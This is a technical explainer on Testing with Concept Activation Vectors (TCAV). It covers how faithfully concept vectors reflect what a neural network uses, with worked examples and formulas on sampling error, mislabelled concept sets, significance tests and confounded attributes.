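# How faithfully TCAV and other concept activation vectors report what a neural network uses

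## What TCAV computes and what it would mean for it to be faithful

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for explaining a trained neural network's predictions in terms of concepts that people already use, such as stripes, the colour red or gender. The user supplies examples of a concept and picks one of the classes that the network can predict. TCAV returns the share of inputs of that class for which moving the network's internal activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class's score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where the running example measures how much stripes matter to the prediction "zebra". Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, apply it to images, tables, text and multimodal data.

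TCAV is a post-hoc method. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) uses that term for explanations computed after training, by methods that do not depend on how the model was designed or trained. A TCAV user needs to read a layer's activations and differentiate the layers above it, but does not need to retrain the model. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can read directly, which may take a lot of work for a team that already has a network that performs well. Kim and colleagues chose a post-hoc method for that reason, but acknowledged that it is difficult to ensure that the explanation correctly reflects the model's complex internals. For example, training a zebra classifier does not force it to represent stripes as a direction, or to represent them at all.

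### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network computes in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. TCAV examines one chosen layer, *l*. For an input *x*, this layer produces a list of *m* numbers, the activation *f*(*x*), which can be treated as a point in *m*-dimensional space. (In a convolutional image network, a layer's output is a grid with several channels, which TCAV flattens into one long list.) The remaining layers, called the downstream network, turn the activation into one raw score per class, the logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. If *h* is the function from an activation to the logit of the class under study, the logit for input *x* is *h*(*f*(*x*)).

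The gradient of *h* at an activation, written ∇*h*, is a list of *m* slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when one of the *m* numbers changes and the others stay fixed. Unless the downstream network is linear, these slopes vary between activations, so TCAV has to compute the gradient separately for each input.

Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, also use derivatives. They differentiate the logit with respect to each pixel and display the results as a picture. This gives many values for each image, and the viewer has to work out what the maps for a class have in common. TCAV differentiates the logit at a hidden layer along a single direction, which gives one number per concept and input.

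### From two sets of examples to one score

The procedure starts with a concept set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a random set of other images for contrast. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the examples can come from outside its training data. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and TCAV ranked arms highest among the concepts they tried.

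The user runs both sets through the network as far as layer *l*, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier consists of a vector *v* and an offset *b*, chosen so that, as far as possible,

The value of *v* · *a* + *b* is positive for activations *a* from the concept set and zero or negative for activations from the random set.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The activations at which the expression equals zero form a flat boundary, and *v* is perpendicular to it (the boundary's "normal") and points to the concept's side. Scaled to length 1, *v* is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The classifier seldom separates the two sets perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy at 80 to 95%. The method for computing a CAV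 also varies. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine and the official code also offers logistic regression, while some later authors skip the classifier and subtract the mean activation of the random set from that of the concept set.

A user can contrast related concepts by replacing the random set with examples of the other concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is stripes. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and use it in many of their experiments.

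Next comes the conceptual sensitivity of each input, which is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [ *h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*)) ] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

In words: push the activation a tiny distance ε along the CAV, let the downstream network recompute the logit, and divide the change by ε. The right-hand form gives the same number without any pushing. The last step is a count over the set *X* of inputs that carry the class's label:

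TCAV score = (number of inputs *x* in *X* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of inputs in *X*)

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept on the class, scores near 0.5 as neutral and scores near 0 as mostly negative. The score depends only on the sign of *S*(*x*), not its size. Kim and colleagues note this and add that a different measure could account for size.

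### A worked example

Take a layer with two units, so that an activation is a pair (*a*₁, *a*₂), and suppose that the classifier has produced the CAV (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Let the downstream network compute the logit *a*₁² − *a*₂. Its gradient is (2*a*₁, −1), and the conceptual sensitivity is

*S* = 0.6 · 2*a*₁ + 0.8 · (−1) = 1.2·*a*₁ − 0.8

Four inputs belong to the class:

| *a*₁ | *S* | Sign |
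|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.56 | negative |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | negative |
| 1 | 0.4 | positive |
| 2 | 1.6 | positive |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. We can check the sensitivity at the activation (1, 0), where the logit is 1, by taking a small step along the CAV. A step of 0.01 leads to (1.006, 0.008), where the logit is about 1.00404. The change in the logit divided by 0.01 is about 0.4, which matches the computed sensitivity.

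In this small network the concept has a regular effect on the class, negative when *a*₁ is below two thirds and positive when it is above. A reader would normally conclude from a score of 0.5 that the concept has no consistent effect.

### Repeating the run and testing the score

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random, and a different random set yields a somewhat different vector. Suppose a second random set changes the CAV in the example to (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity becomes 1.6·*a*₁ − 0.6, its sign changes for the input with *a*₁ = 0.5, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the network and the concept set are unchanged. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that scores can vary by about this much in practice, with 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

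Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random examples, and submit the resulting scores to a two-sided t-test. With *R* runs, the test divides the distance between the mean score and 0.5 by the standard error of that mean:

*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √*R*)

A large value in either direction counts as evidence that the concept is relevant to the class. The test also applies a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold when several hypotheses are tested, in this case by half. In one middle layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" consistently ranked as the most important.

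In a variant of the test, Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs using the same concept set and new random sets. They also train CAVs that separate one random set from another. They then test whether the concept's scores differ from the random ones at *p* < 0.01, using Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. They use the mean score of the random CAVs as the neutral value, so they don't have to assume it is 0.5, though it is often very close.

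### Faithfulness and three things easily taken for it

Kim and colleagues' code page presents TCAV as a way to understand what signals a network uses for its predictions. An explanation of those signals is a factual claim about the network, and it is faithful if it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, meaning whatever in the network produces its output. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras is faithful if more of the network's stripe representation would raise the zebra logit for about nine in ten zebra pictures.

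Measuring this agreement is harder than defining it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restricts the term "faithfulness" to explanations of one output for one input, and notes that even for these, existing measures can rank the same two explanations differently. TCAV describes a whole class, so those measures do not apply to it directly. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal steps. It holds that post-hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness. TCAV fits neither description well, because it produces no predictions to compare with the network's, and it refers to a direction inside the network without describing the computation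 that uses it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than as yes or no. Every explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. This standard is sensible for TCAV, because its scores may be accurate for colours in one network and misleading for facial features in another.

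Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, is separate from faithfulness. Kim and colleagues report that TCAV found red important for fire engines and stripes for zebras, which matches common sense. This match is reassuring about TCAV only if we already know that the network works in the way common sense suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would not need it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system but learn nothing about how the model makes its decisions.

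An implausible result can also be correct. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate that sign with a higher grade. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, so the score was consistent with an error in the model.

Stability across runs is also different from faithfulness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists correctness separately from consistency (the same input gets the same explanation), continuity, and coherence with prior beliefs. A program that printed 0.8 for every concept would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the network. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that as the number of random examples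 *N* grows, a CAV settles on a limiting direction and its variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, but their theorem does not establish that this limit is the direction of the concept. Instability does count against a score, because two conflicting answers about the same network cannot both be right. But the significance test varies only the random set, so a fault in the concept set recurs in all 500 runs and can produce a significant result.

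The last neighbouring property is decodability. Information is decodable if a probe, a small model trained on a network's activations, can read it from them. A layer can carry information that later layers ignore, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a once common view that a linear probe does reveal features the network uses, because such a simple probe can hardly have invented them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing as a possible case of ignored information, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes everything one could decode from a representation from the part that downstream computations use. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), probes read a person's birth year along a direction in a language model's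 activations, but changing the activations along that direction barely changes the model's answer.

### What the gradient adds

The classifier that produces a CAV is a linear probe. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) survey CAVs and probing in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* and find that the main difference is in the labels. A CAV comes from a two-way classifier for one concept, whereas probing typically uses one classifier with several classes. They also report the standard objection to probing, which is that the probe is a separate model and may pick up a correlation that the network never uses. This objection would apply fully to TCAV if the method ended with the classifier.

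TCAV improves on plain probing by also computing a directional derivative. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the directional derivative shows whether the network uses it in the prediction. The derivative is computed through the network's downstream layers, which play no part in fitting the CAV.

A third unit in the worked example shows the benefit. Let *a*₃ be high whenever the concept is present and low otherwise, while the logit remains *a*₁² − *a*₂. A probe on *a*₃ would be perfectly accurate. With the CAV (0, 0, 1), however, the gradient (2*a*₁, −1, 0) gives *S* = 0 for every input, and TCAV correctly registers that the logit does not respond to the concept. (The score is then 0, which a reader could mistake for a strong negative influence, since the count treats zero and negative sensitivities alike.)

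### Three links that must all hold

TCAV measures the network's gradient along a direction derived from the user's examples. The resulting score is faithful only if the examples give the right direction, that direction represents the concept on every input, and the score measures how much the network relies on the concept. Kim and colleagues checked the final scores on networks trained with captioned pictures, where they could estimate what each network had used. For an ordinary network, nobody has such an estimate to check the score against.

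Whether the examples give the right direction depends on the two sets and on the fitting method, and a small error can change the score completely. In the network with three units, the concept lies entirely in *a*₃, and the correct sensitivity is zero. Suppose that the images in the concept set also have slightly higher values of *a*₁, and that the classifier returns (0.1, 0, 0.995), which is less than six degrees from the correct direction. The sensitivity is then 0.2·*a*₁, which is positive for all four inputs. The score rises from 0 to 1, so the concept seems to favour the class on every input even though the network ignores it.

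A direction that is right on average may still be wrong for particular inputs. TCAV uses one vector for every member of the class, which is accurate only if adding the concept shifts every activation in the same direction. In the earlier network with two units and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the concept might actually shift the activation along (0.8, −0.6) for the input with *a*₁ = 0.2. The logit would then rise at a rate of 0.92, but TCAV would compute −0.56. In a real network, stripes on a zebra and stripes on a shirt might shift activations in different directions, and the fitted vector would be a compromise between the two.

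Even if the CAV's direction is correct and holds everywhere, the derivative may not show whether the network relies on the concept. Saying that a network relies on stripes usually means that its output would be different without them, or with many more of them. The derivative describes an infinitesimal change around the present activation, and the TCAV score keeps only its sign. For the input with *a*₁ = 0.5, the sensitivity is −0.2, so a negative sign enters the score. But moving the same activation a full unit along the CAV raises *a*₁ to 1.1 and increases *a*₂ by 0.8, so the logit rises by 1.21 − 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.16.

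## Concept vectors learned from few or mislabelled examples

A new random set changes the CAV, and another thirty pictures of stripes would change it too, so a CAV is a statistical estimate. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector and derive its mean and covariance for several fitting methods. The user wants the vector that unlimited, correctly labelled examples would give. Small example sets and wrong labels both push the estimate away from it, and the user may not notice this from the classifier's accuracy or the significance test.

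### How an accurate classifier can have the wrong direction

A network layer usually has far more dimensions than the user has examples. One layer near the output of the image classifier ResNet50 produces 100,352 numbers per picture, while a user might have 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. Requiring *v* · *a* + *b* to equal exactly 1 for each concept picture and −1 for each random one gives 120 equations in 100,353 unknowns. Unless the activations are arranged in some special way, infinitely many vectors solve these equations, even if the labels are shuffled. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the direction represents the concept. The fitting method determines which solution the user gets, such as the one with the widest gap between the two sets.

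Accuracy on new pictures is a better check, but very different vectors can also score well on it. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted CAVs with 60 pictures per concept from Broden, a collection of images with concept labels, and 60 random pictures from ImageNet. They kept the concept pictures fixed, drew 30 different random sets, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the ResNet50 layer above, linear support vector machines classified 98% of new pictures correctly, but the average cosine between pairs of CAVs was only 0.19, an angle of about 79 degrees. In EVA-02-L/14, a larger network, the accuracy was 95% and the average cosine was 0.12.

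If thirty concept vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.19, they cannot all be close to the true direction, because no direction can have an average cosine above 0.47 with them.

### The expected error of a difference of means

The size of the error is easiest to calculate for the simplest CAV, the mean concept activation minus the mean random activation. Suppose that activations have *d* independent dimensions and that each dimension has variance 1 in both sets. Let δ be the true difference between the two means, which is the pattern direction. (A classifier that aims only to separate the sets may settle on another direction even with unlimited data.) With *n* concept examples and *N* random ones, the CAV before scaling is

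*w* = δ + *e*

where *e* is the sampling error. In any one dimension, the mean of *n* independent values with variance 1 has variance 1/*n*, and the mean of the random set has variance 1/*N*. The two means are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum. Adding up all *d* dimensions gives

Expected squared length of *e* = *d*(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of *w* is then roughly the sum of the two squared lengths, and

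cosine between *w* and δ ≈ |δ| / √( |δ|² + *d*(1/*n* + 1/*N*) )

In an example with *d* = 1000, a true difference of length 5 makes the concept strong, because a classifier with the right direction would sort 99.4% of new pictures correctly.

| Concept examples | Random examples | Expected squared error | Cosine with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 66.7 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 1000 | 34.3 | 0.65 |
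| 30 | unlimited | 33.3 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 1000 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 30, of which 9 are random pictures | 1000 | 34.3 | 0.51 |

With 30 concept examples and 1000 random ones, the CAV is about 49 degrees from the true concept direction. Using unlimited random examples only raises the cosine between the two directions from 0.649 to 0.655, because nearly all of the error comes from having just 30 concept examples. Using 300 concept examples raises the cosine to 0.92.

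The cosine formula uses the expected squared error, which in 1000 dimensions usually differs from the actual squared error by about 5%. It also ignores the part of the error along δ, typically about 0.2 compared with a true length of 5. The assumptions about the data matter more. Real activations are correlated and their dimensions have different variances, so the total variance replaces *d*, and the error concentrates in the directions where activations vary most, which the downstream network may use. The calculation also treats the pictures as independent, but thirty near-duplicates from one search query carry less information than thirty unrelated pictures.

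Schmalwasser and colleagues propose this kind of CAV under the name FastCAV. They subtract the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept set, which gives the same direction as the difference of means because the overall mean lies on the line between the two sets' means. FastCAV needs only sums, with no iterative fitting, and was on average 46.4 times faster than a support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times. In the ResNet50 layer it took 0.3 seconds per CAV instead of 13.8. Averaged over layers, it was one or two percentage points more accurate on new pictures in six of the seven networks where the support vector machine finished within four days, and three points less accurate in the seventh.

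FastCAV is sometimes much less accurate than a support vector machine. For one CAV after the tenth layer of the image network ViT-B/16, FastCAV reached 55% accuracy and the support vector machine reached 95%. The two methods differed by more than 25 points in 2.8% of CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that FastCAV does much worse when the means of the two sets of examples are close together compared with the spread of the sets.

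They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, because accuracy stayed high from that point on. This is a sensible minimum for accuracy, but learning the right direction takes more examples. In the model with 1000 dimensions, 60 examples in each set give about 95% accuracy on new pictures but a cosine of only 0.65. A user who sees 95% accuracy cannot tell whether the direction is right, because a weak concept with the right direction can give the same accuracy as a strong concept with the wrong one.

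### Mislabelled examples

Suppose 9 of the 30 concept pictures are mislabelled random pictures. The expected mean of the concept set then lies only 70% of the way from the random mean to the true concept mean, so the difference shrinks from 5 to 3.5. The sampling error stays the same, because the wrong pictures vary as much as the right ones. The cosine becomes 3.5 / √(3.5² + 34.3), or about 0.51, as in the last row of the table.

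Removing the nine wrong pictures would leave 21 good ones and raise the cosine to 0.58, and replacing them with correct ones would restore it to 0.65. So it's worth cleaning a small concept set even if this makes it smaller. Wrong labels in the random set have a similar effect. If 10% of the random pictures contain stripes, the difference shrinks by another tenth of its true length.

If the wrong pictures resemble the random set, they shorten the difference vector without changing its direction, so more data can make up for them. With 300 concept pictures, 30% of them random, the cosine is 0.86. If the wrong pictures share some other feature, they pull the mean towards it, and collecting more pictures in the same way won't help.

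The figure of 0.51 is calculated for a difference of means, and no experiment on a real network supports it. Support vector machines are probably affected in a similar way. Their CAV is a weighted sum of only the support vectors, which are the examples on or inside the margin. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on 50 concept and 50 random pictures in ResNet50, 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones were support vectors, so most mislabelled pictures would enter the sum.

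### How the vector settles as random examples increase

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) did an early study of how much the choice of random examples matters. They trained CAVs for "fins", "tail" and "fur" and measured the share of test pictures with the concept that each CAV retrieved. For tails in the image network VGG16, the share ranged from 18% to 86% over 50 random seeds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Their negative examples were arrays of random noise rather than photographs, so the figures may not apply to the usual procedure.

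They proposed two remedies, both of which average several linear models. The first shifts every input in the direction that raises the network's score for its predicted class, which moves the two sets apart. The second adds a step that draws the negative examples from a space perpendicular to the concept activations. The first reduced the standard deviation for tails to 6.4 points and the two together reduced it to 12.9, although the abstract attributes the 6.4 to the perpendicular sampling. But a CAV that retrieves more pictures isn't necessarily more faithful. Shifting the examples along the network's gradient could even tilt the CAV towards that gradient and inflate the sensitivities that TCAV computes.

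Wenkmann and Garreau supply the theory. They keep *n* concept examples fixed, draw *N* random ones from the training data, and ask what happens to the CAV as *N* grows. This matches common practice, since labelled concept pictures are expensive and random ones are nearly free. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on long vectors, and it has four assumptions:

- The random activations surround the mean of the concept set, so that some fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
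- The classifier's offset falls at a rate that matches the growing imbalance between the sets.
- The fitted vector, β_N, converges to some fixed vector β_∞.
- Very large random activations are rare enough, which is true of any bounded distribution and of a Gaussian one.

Under these assumptions, √*N*(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The total variance of the CAV, the sum of its entries' variances, therefore falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so using ten times as many random examples reduces it to a tenth. The theorem assumes that the vector converges and gives the rate at which it does so. Wenkmann and Garreau call convergence their central assumption.

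They derive the same rate for three other methods. For the difference of means, the variance is exactly the total variance of the random activations divided by *N*, which is the *d*/*N* term in the calculation above. For concept activation regions, which replace the flat boundary with a curved one, they prove an upper bound proportional to 1/*N*. Their result for support vector machines needs more caution because the loss is an average over all *n* + *N* examples, so the weight of a fixed concept set shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Their limiting objective contains no concept examples, so a vector that minimises it cannot represent the concept. Users of this method should weight the two sets equally before making the random set very large.

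The image experiments used textures such as stripes, with ResNet50 and several other networks. The tabular experiments used census data, with "male" and "female" as concepts in a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The text experiments used groups of adjectives in film reviews, and the multimodal experiments matched zebra pictures to a caption. Each experiment increased *N* from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each size, and was repeated ten times. In every setting, the variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/*N*, though often towards a value above zero.

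### Why scores vary after the vector has settled

Each input's gradient is fixed, so the variance of its sensitivity also falls as 1/*N*. The TCAV score behaves differently because it is the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity. If an input's sensitivity is exactly zero under the limiting CAV, it will be slightly above or below zero in any actual run, and positive about half the time however small the deviation. If 20 of the 100 inputs in a class are like this and have similar gradients, they change sign together, and the score can jump by 0.2 between runs even when the CAVs are almost identical. Inputs with sensitivities close to zero behave the same way until the CAV is precise enough to settle their signs.

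In their main text, Wenkmann and Garreau describe the variance of the scores as roughly constant in most settings, but the curves they fit in the appendix fall at first and then level off. The values below follow from those curves for one middle layer of ResNet50.

| Method | CAV variance, *N* = 10 | CAV variance, *N* = 300 | Standard deviation of score, *N* = 10 | Standard deviation of score, *N* = 300 |
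|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.022 |

These scores are fairly stable, but others aren't. When a support vector machine is trained on the concept "female" in the first layer of the income network, the fitted variance levels off at 0.07, a standard deviation of about 0.27. A single score from that layer is therefore nearly useless, however many random examples are used.

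Averaging over runs solves this problem, because the mean of *s* independent scores has 1/*s* of the variance of one score, including the part that more random examples don't remove. Suppose a user has 300 random pictures for the ResNet50 layer and uses logistic regression. One run with all 300 has a variance of about 0.0015 by the fitted curve, while the average of ten runs with 30 each has a variance of about 0.0003.

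Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible when a stable vector is needed, for example to steer a model by adding it to the activations. For a stable score, they recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of random examples each. They add that the right numbers depend on the network, the layer and the implementation. Small random sets can also bias the score, which the variance doesn't measure. A noisier CAV gives more directional derivatives the wrong sign, which moves each input's average contribution towards one half, so the average of many noisy runs can be stable and still understate a real effect.

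### The concept set never changes

In all of this theory the concept examples are fixed, so the limiting vector inherits whatever error they contain. For logistic regression, the proof shows how. In the limit, the vector β must satisfy

Weighted mean of the random activations = mean of the concept set − (λ/*n*)β

where each random activation *z* has a weight proportional to exp(β · *z*) and λ is the strength of the penalty. The concept examples enter this equation only through their mean and their number. If thirty pictures give a poor estimate of the mean, an infinite random set leads precisely to the wrong vector.

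The resulting stability can be misleading, as the model with 1000 dimensions shows. Suppose each run uses the same 30 concept pictures and a new set of 1000 random ones. Two CAVs then share the true difference and the error from the concept pictures, and differ only in the small error from the random ones. Their expected cosine with each other is about (25 + 33.3) / (25 + 34.3), or 0.98, but their cosine with the true difference is still 0.65. FastCAV's better stability calls for the same caution. In the ResNet50 layer, its vectors had an average cosine of 0.82 with each other, compared with 0.19 for support vector machines. Schmalwasser and colleagues say this is partly because only the overall mean changes between runs.

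In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau instead vary the number of concept examples, which they draw from a common pool, and leave the procedure for the random examples unchanged. In all four kinds of data, larger concept sets made the CAVs and the sensitivities more stable, as expected from the *d*/*n* term. The scores improved less predictably, again because of inputs near zero. They also warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

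### What the significance test establishes

Random errors affect the sign of a sensitivity less than they affect the CAV itself. Suppose the gradient *g* at some input has length 1. Before scaling, the sensitivity is *g* · δ + *g* · *e*. The error *e* is spread over 1000 dimensions, and its component along *g* has a standard deviation of √(1/*n* + 1/*N*), about 0.19 for 30 concept and 1000 random examples. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the concept, *g* · δ is 0.5, and the sign is right more than 99% of the time even though the CAV is 49 degrees off. This may explain why Schmalwasser and colleagues got similar TCAV results from FastCAV and from the far less stable support vector machines. For ladybugs in GoogLeNet, for example, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged".

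The sign is much less reliable when the network ignores the concept, which is when users most need the significance test. Kim and colleagues expected a meaningful concept to give consistent scores over many runs, but the runs share the same concept examples, so a chance feature of those examples also gives consistent scores.

For example, suppose a class's inputs all have the same gradient, of length 1 and perpendicular to δ, so the correct sensitivity is zero. Suppose also that the concept set and each random set contain 30 pictures. The concept set adds a constant error to the sensitivity, with a typical size of 1/√30 ≈ 0.18. Each new random set adds a fresh error of the same typical size. If the constant error is +0.18, the sensitivity is positive in 84% of the runs, and the mean score is 0.84. Over 500 runs the standard error is about 0.016, and *t* is about 21, far beyond any usual threshold.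 Another 30 pictures of the same concept could just as easily give a mean score of 0.16, which would be equally significant in the opposite direction.

Inputs in a real class have different gradients, so the mean score would usually be less extreme, but the test can detect much smaller effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, a mean of 0.54 is significant after 500 runs. Adding runs makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard error but not the constant error. Nicolson and colleagues' version of the test, which uses random CAVs as the baseline, also reuses the concept set and has the same weakness.

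A significant result shows that the direction from the random pictures to this particular concept set has a consistent effect on the class, which rules out the choice of random set as the explanation for the effect. It doesn't show that the vector represents the concept, or that other examples of the concept would give the same result.

Users can check the second point by changing the concept set as well. They can divide the concept pictures into two halves, fit a CAV to each with separate random sets, and compare the two vectors and their scores. In the model, the cosine between two such CAVs is the square of each one's cosine with the vector that unlimited pictures from the same source would give. Two halves of 30 pictures, each with 1000 random ones, would have a cosine of about 0.42, the square of the 0.65 in the table. If every picture of stripes in that source is also a picture of fabric,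 comparing the two CAVs will not reveal that both mix stripes with fabric.

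## Example sets that teach a different concept

Thousands of striped pictures would remove most of the sampling error. But if every picture also showed an animal on grass, the CAV would represent a mixture of stripes, animals and grass.

### How an unwanted attribute enters the vector

Suppose that stripes shift a layer's activation by a vector *s* and grass shifts it by a vector *u*, whatever else the picture contains. Every concept picture shows stripes and no random picture does. Grass appears in a share *q*₁ of the concept set and a share *q*₀ of the random set. With unlimited examples, the two means are

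Mean of the concept set = base + *s* + *q*₁*u*

Mean of the random set = base + *q*₀*u*

and their difference, the CAV before scaling, is

*w* = *s* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*u*

The unwanted part of the CAV is proportional to the difference between the shares of pictures that show grass in the two sets. If all the striped pictures and 10% of the random ones show grass, the CAV is *s* + 0.9*u*. When *s* and *u* are perpendicular and equally long, the CAV is 42 degrees from the direction of stripes. Animals add another term of the same form. Grass adds nothing to the CAV if it is equally common in both sets, even if it appears in every picture.

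The conceptual sensitivity becomes a mixture too:

∇*h* · *w* = ∇*h* · *s* + 0.9(∇*h* · *u*)

Suppose the example images for stripes contain more grass than the random images. If the network ignores stripes and treats grass as evidence for "zebra", the TCAV score for stripes is 1. If stripes raise the logit at a rate of 0.5 and grass lowers it at a rate of 1, the directional derivative for stripes is −0.4, and stripes seem to count against the class. Both results pass the significance test because every new random set has roughly the same small share of grass.

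### Accuracy does not reveal the mixture

New test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so grass helps the classifier on both. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how accurate a classifier can be when it relies on things that tend to appear with the concept. For each of 148 object concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on ResNet50 activations, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 other pictures that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and used these as the concept set for a second probe. Although the second probe was trained without any pictures of the object, it classified 74% of new pictures correctly on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

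The two vectors had a mean cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar scenes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. But the procedure itself produces some of the similarity. The second probe reuses the first one's negative pictures, and its positive pictures were chosen because they scored high on the first vector. This selection would make the two vectors more similar even without any confounding attribute.

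Their visual evidence doesn't have this problem. The images they generated to match the "car" vector as closely as possible contained road and vegetation.

One remedy is to add hard negatives, pictures that contain the companions but not the concept, such as empty roads. These raise *q*₀ in the formula and close the gap. Another is to use outlines of the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained vectors whose contributions at each position in the picture had to match the outline, and the resulting "car" vector responded more strongly to shiny metal than to road. Outlines can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels, such as stripes and the fabric they are printed on.

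### Entanglement in the Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if the CAV also separates pictures that show that concept from pictures that don't. To study this, they built Elements, a generator of synthetic pictures of four objects each. The user controls which colours, shapes and textures can occur together. The classes are combinations of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles", and one picture can belong to several classes.

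They trained one network on each of three versions of the data. For each concept, they fitted several CAVs, each with a different random set, and then averaged the cosines between the CAVs of different concepts.

| Rule for the pictures | Cosine between "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
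| Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept |

The last result follows from the example sets alone. In Elements, every object in a concept set has the concept, and its other properties can be any that the rules allow. Under the strictest rule, the "red" pictures and the "triangle" pictures all show four red triangles, so the two CAVs must agree however the network represents colour and shape.

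Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class whose label depends only on texture and shape. In the unrestricted version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. They consider this score misleading because the network probably wasn't using colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles.

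This argument is weaker than it looks, because under that rule a red striped object is always a striped triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for the class without making any mistakes. The test pictures contain no red squares that could reveal this. The high score for red may be correct, or it may come from the examples, which show red only on triangles. Running the network on red striped squares, which the generator could easily draw, would help show which explanation is right.

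Entanglement can also be negative. The CAVs for red, green and blue had negative cosines with one another, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has encoded the fact that an object has only one colour. But subtraction produces the same pattern by itself. Red objects make up all of the "red" set and a third of the random set, while green and blue fall from a third each to nothing. The difference of means is therefore

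(2/3)red − (1/3)green − (1/3)blue

Even if the network represents the colours as perpendicular vectors of equal length, two such CAVs have a cosine of −0.5 when there are three colours. With *k* colours the cosine is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six. This agrees with the finding that the negative cosines were weaker in a version of Elements with six colours. So a CAV for red partly means "not green" and "not blue", and a class that depends on the absence of green may get a high score for red.

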